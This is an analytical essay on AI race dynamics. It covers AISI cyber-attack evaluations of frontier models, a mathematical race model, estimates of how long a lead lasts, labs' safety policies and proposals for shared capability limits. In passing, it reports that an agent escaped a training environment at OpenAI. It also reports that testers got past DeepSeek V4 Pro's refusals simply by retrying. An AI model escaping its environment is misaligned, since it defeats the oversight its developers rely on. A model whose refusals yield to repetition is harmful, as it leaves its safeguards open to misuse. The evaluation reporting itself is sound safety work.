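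Anthropic's partners had an exclusive advantage for about three weeks at most. By 30 April, AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.5 was on general sale, as Willison (2026) noted. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company, in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder cautions that these simulated networks had no active defenders. OpenAI had almost certainly trained GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos, so Anthropic's caution could hardly have delayed it.

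But GPT-5.5 stayed on OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI could monitor its use and close accounts. For defenders, the date when anyone can download a comparable model matters more. For this reason, AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models "preparation time". About four months after Anthropic's announcement, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals just by trying again.

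The value of those four months depends on how many flaws defenders fixed, and finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. Still, the objection that restraint is futile is too strong in this case, because Anthropic gave some defenders a head start even though it could not keep the capability rare.

Anthropic also found a way to sell most of what it had held back. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes Fable and Mythos as the same model with different safeguards. The current public versions decline high-risk requests in cybersecurity and life science or pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page shows that access to Mythos 5.1 remained limited to a few vetted organisations.

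### The race model

A firm may see a danger and still continue because it expects a rival to do so. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this pressure with a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

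The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To beat a leader with safety level *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team will therefore race whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, and the safest level the leader can choose without losing is

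*s* = Δ / *e*

or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than that. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.25, it can afford 0.8. A fast follower makes the race more dangerous by making Δ small.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these overall chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
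|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, as does a higher *μ*, meaning that skill matters more than cutting corners. Extra teams usually increase it. The risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because they have less reason to gamble. By that logic, public benchmark scores and the rankings based on them could be harmful. But rivals can't check an agreement without information about each other, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust.

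The model is too simple for these percentages to serve as forecasts for real companies. It assumes one race with one winner, whereas the leading AI laboratories overtake each other every few weeks and several earn large revenues. It also assumes that every precaution slows developers down, though some safety work makes an AI system more useful to customers. And it leaves out followers' ability to learn from the leader, which is most of what makes fast following possible.

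### An illustration: how long a lead lasts after the leader stops

A leader can also save its lead and use it for safety work when it most needs the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment research. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

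The leaders don't have a year's lead to give up, since open-weight models are only about four months behind on most public indices. But followers might slow down too if the leader stopped. mtslive's *America First* points out a tension between two claims American companies often make: that they can't slow down because China would overtake them, and that Chinese models improve by copying American ones. If the second claim is mostly true, slowing American models alone might slow everyone, without a treaty.

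To see how much this could matter, suppose that a leader is *L* months ahead and that a share *d* of the follower's progress depends on the leader's. When the leader stops, the follower continues at 1 − *d* of its former speed, so the lead lasts

*L* / (1 − *d*) months

For a lead of four months, this gives:

| Share that depends on the leader (*d*) | Months until the follower catches up |
|---|---|
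| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 16 |

For a four-month lead to last a year, *d* would have to be two-thirds. For two years, it would have to be five-sixths.

A leader that slows down instead of stopping keeps its lead for longer. If it continues at a fraction *r* of its old speed, a lead of *L* months lasts *L* / [(1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)] months. At half speed, a four-month lead lasts eight months when *d* is 0 and 16 when *d* is 0.5. But the leader devotes less of its effort to safety during that time, because it is still making its models more capable.

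The formula assumes that the leader stops helping followers on the day it stops training. This is roughly true if its best model is still private. But if the leader goes on selling its best model, followers can still distill it, and they also know that its results are possible. In that case they may catch up in about four months, whatever *d* is. They would slow down only afterwards, when they had nobody left to copy and had to choose their own direction.

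### What followers would do without a leader

Nobody has measured *d*. mtslive calls its argument speculation and suggests that someone try to find out how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

Some of the evidence points to a high value, including the quick gains in distillation experiments and Epoch AI's guess that distillation narrows a gap in computing power several-fold. The American agencies' claims about Chinese laboratories would imply an even higher value, but the published evidence for those claims is weak.

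Other evidence suggests that Chinese laboratories depend less on American models. Moonshot must have pre-trained Kimi K3 before Claude Fable 5 went on sale. Arena's head, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. GLM-5.3 is a better test, because Zhipu could not buy answers from Mythos Preview and still nearly matched it at developing attacks. However, GLM-5.3 could have learned from GPT-5.5 or other models. Chinese researchers have also invented techniques that American laboratories now use, so the dependence is partly mutual.

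A *d* of two-thirds looks too high for the best Chinese laboratories, but one-half is hard to rule out. *d* may also differ between skills, since followers depend more on the leader when building a new kind of model than when steadily improving an old one.

The answer changes if only one American company stops. Followers could then distill the other companies' models, so *d* would be close to zero. The relevant lead would also be the company's lead over other closed laboratories, which would be much shorter than four months.

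OpenAI has paused training for short periods. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July break-in forced the company to do so. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost", though no figure was given. By mid-November OpenAI was still second in Artificial Analysis' general ranking, so a short pause didn't stop it from competing with the leading developers.

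### What safety policies say about rivals

Several laboratories' safety policies take rivals into account. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

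Later policies mostly explain when a firm may relax its own rules. In October 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and to press the American government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, but said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it followed its own framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A year later Anthropic went further, promising to delay development only if it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

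Each developer that follows a rival adds its own risk of accidents during development. If each independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a second developer nearly doubles the total risk. The usual reasoning, that a second release adds little harm once a rival has released something dangerous, makes sense for a skill that anyone can already download but much less for these accidents.

Fast following also weakens these promises. A rival may reach the same threshold within months, which could release a company from its own safeguards soon after they begin to cost it money. A promise that applies only to the leader ends once a rival catches up, and each company decides for itself whether it is leading.

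### Proposals for shared limits

If no laboratory can slow down alone, the laboratories could agree to slow down together. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They acknowledged that competitive pressure prevents any one laboratory from acting alone.

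Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to allowing the evaluators in. Amodei concedes that some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

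On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that such limits could use (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. For *N* tokens, to which the model gives probabilities *q*₁ to *q*_N, it is

exp[−(1/*N*) Σ log *q*ₜ]

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and lower perplexity is better. Laboratories would adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, although he acknowledged that they would help competitors judge the company's position.

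Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each step. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. But Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

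Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's equivalent figures and offered to collaborate, but doubted that the measure alone could support a limit. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of what makes them useful. Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

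OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit at GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress on reasoning models. Scores are also hard to compare between companies because companies split text into tokens differently.

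In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that progress among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity is 52% as fast as progress among the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress.

Such a limit could also make followers' work easier. If leaders could improve their models only through reinforcement learning, they would concentrate on the kind of progress that rivals seem to copy fastest, judging by how much sooner rivals matched o1 than GPT-4. The limit would bind Chinese laboratories only if they joined, and none of the late-2026 proposals explains how to persuade them.

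### The case for not holding back

Many people who take the risks seriously still think leaders should keep going. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders will shape the rules and norms for everyone else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If *d* is low, an American pause could give Chinese companies the lead within months. They would still have much less computing power, so they might not pull far ahead even if they caught up quickly.

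A leader may also have more influence over how others behave. Around 2022 some people had the impression that Anthropic would avoid advancing the frontier with its launches, though it never made a firm public commitment to do so. Amodei now argues that good safety practices spread more easily from the leading company, because competitors copy whatever attracts the best recruits. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission.

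Holding back is also expensive. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as near the frontier at a 40% lower cost, and argues that such models threaten the leaders' prices and the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. A company that delayed its next model would have to pay for its data centres from sales of an older model while cheaper rivals caught up. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, so a slowdown could hurt many people outside the industry.

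Other critics worry about who gains from restraint. Willison (2026) reports on a letter, which Anthropic did not sign, that defends open-weight models as part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology and improving it. Restricted access tends to favour large, well-connected organisations. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing it down. Karpf doesn't oppose slowing down, but doesn't trust the industry to police itself. A follower has good reason to be suspicious of limits that the leaders designed, since Amodei himself says that coordinated pacing would let the leaders gain time without losing their commercial advantage.

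If AI speeds up medicine as much as its developers expect, delaying it would also let more people die of diseases it could have helped cure. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely could reasonably refuse to give up a year of medical progress to reduce the risk slightly. That objection is much weaker against safeguards like Fable 5's, which restrict a few dangerous skills and leave most of the model's abilities available.
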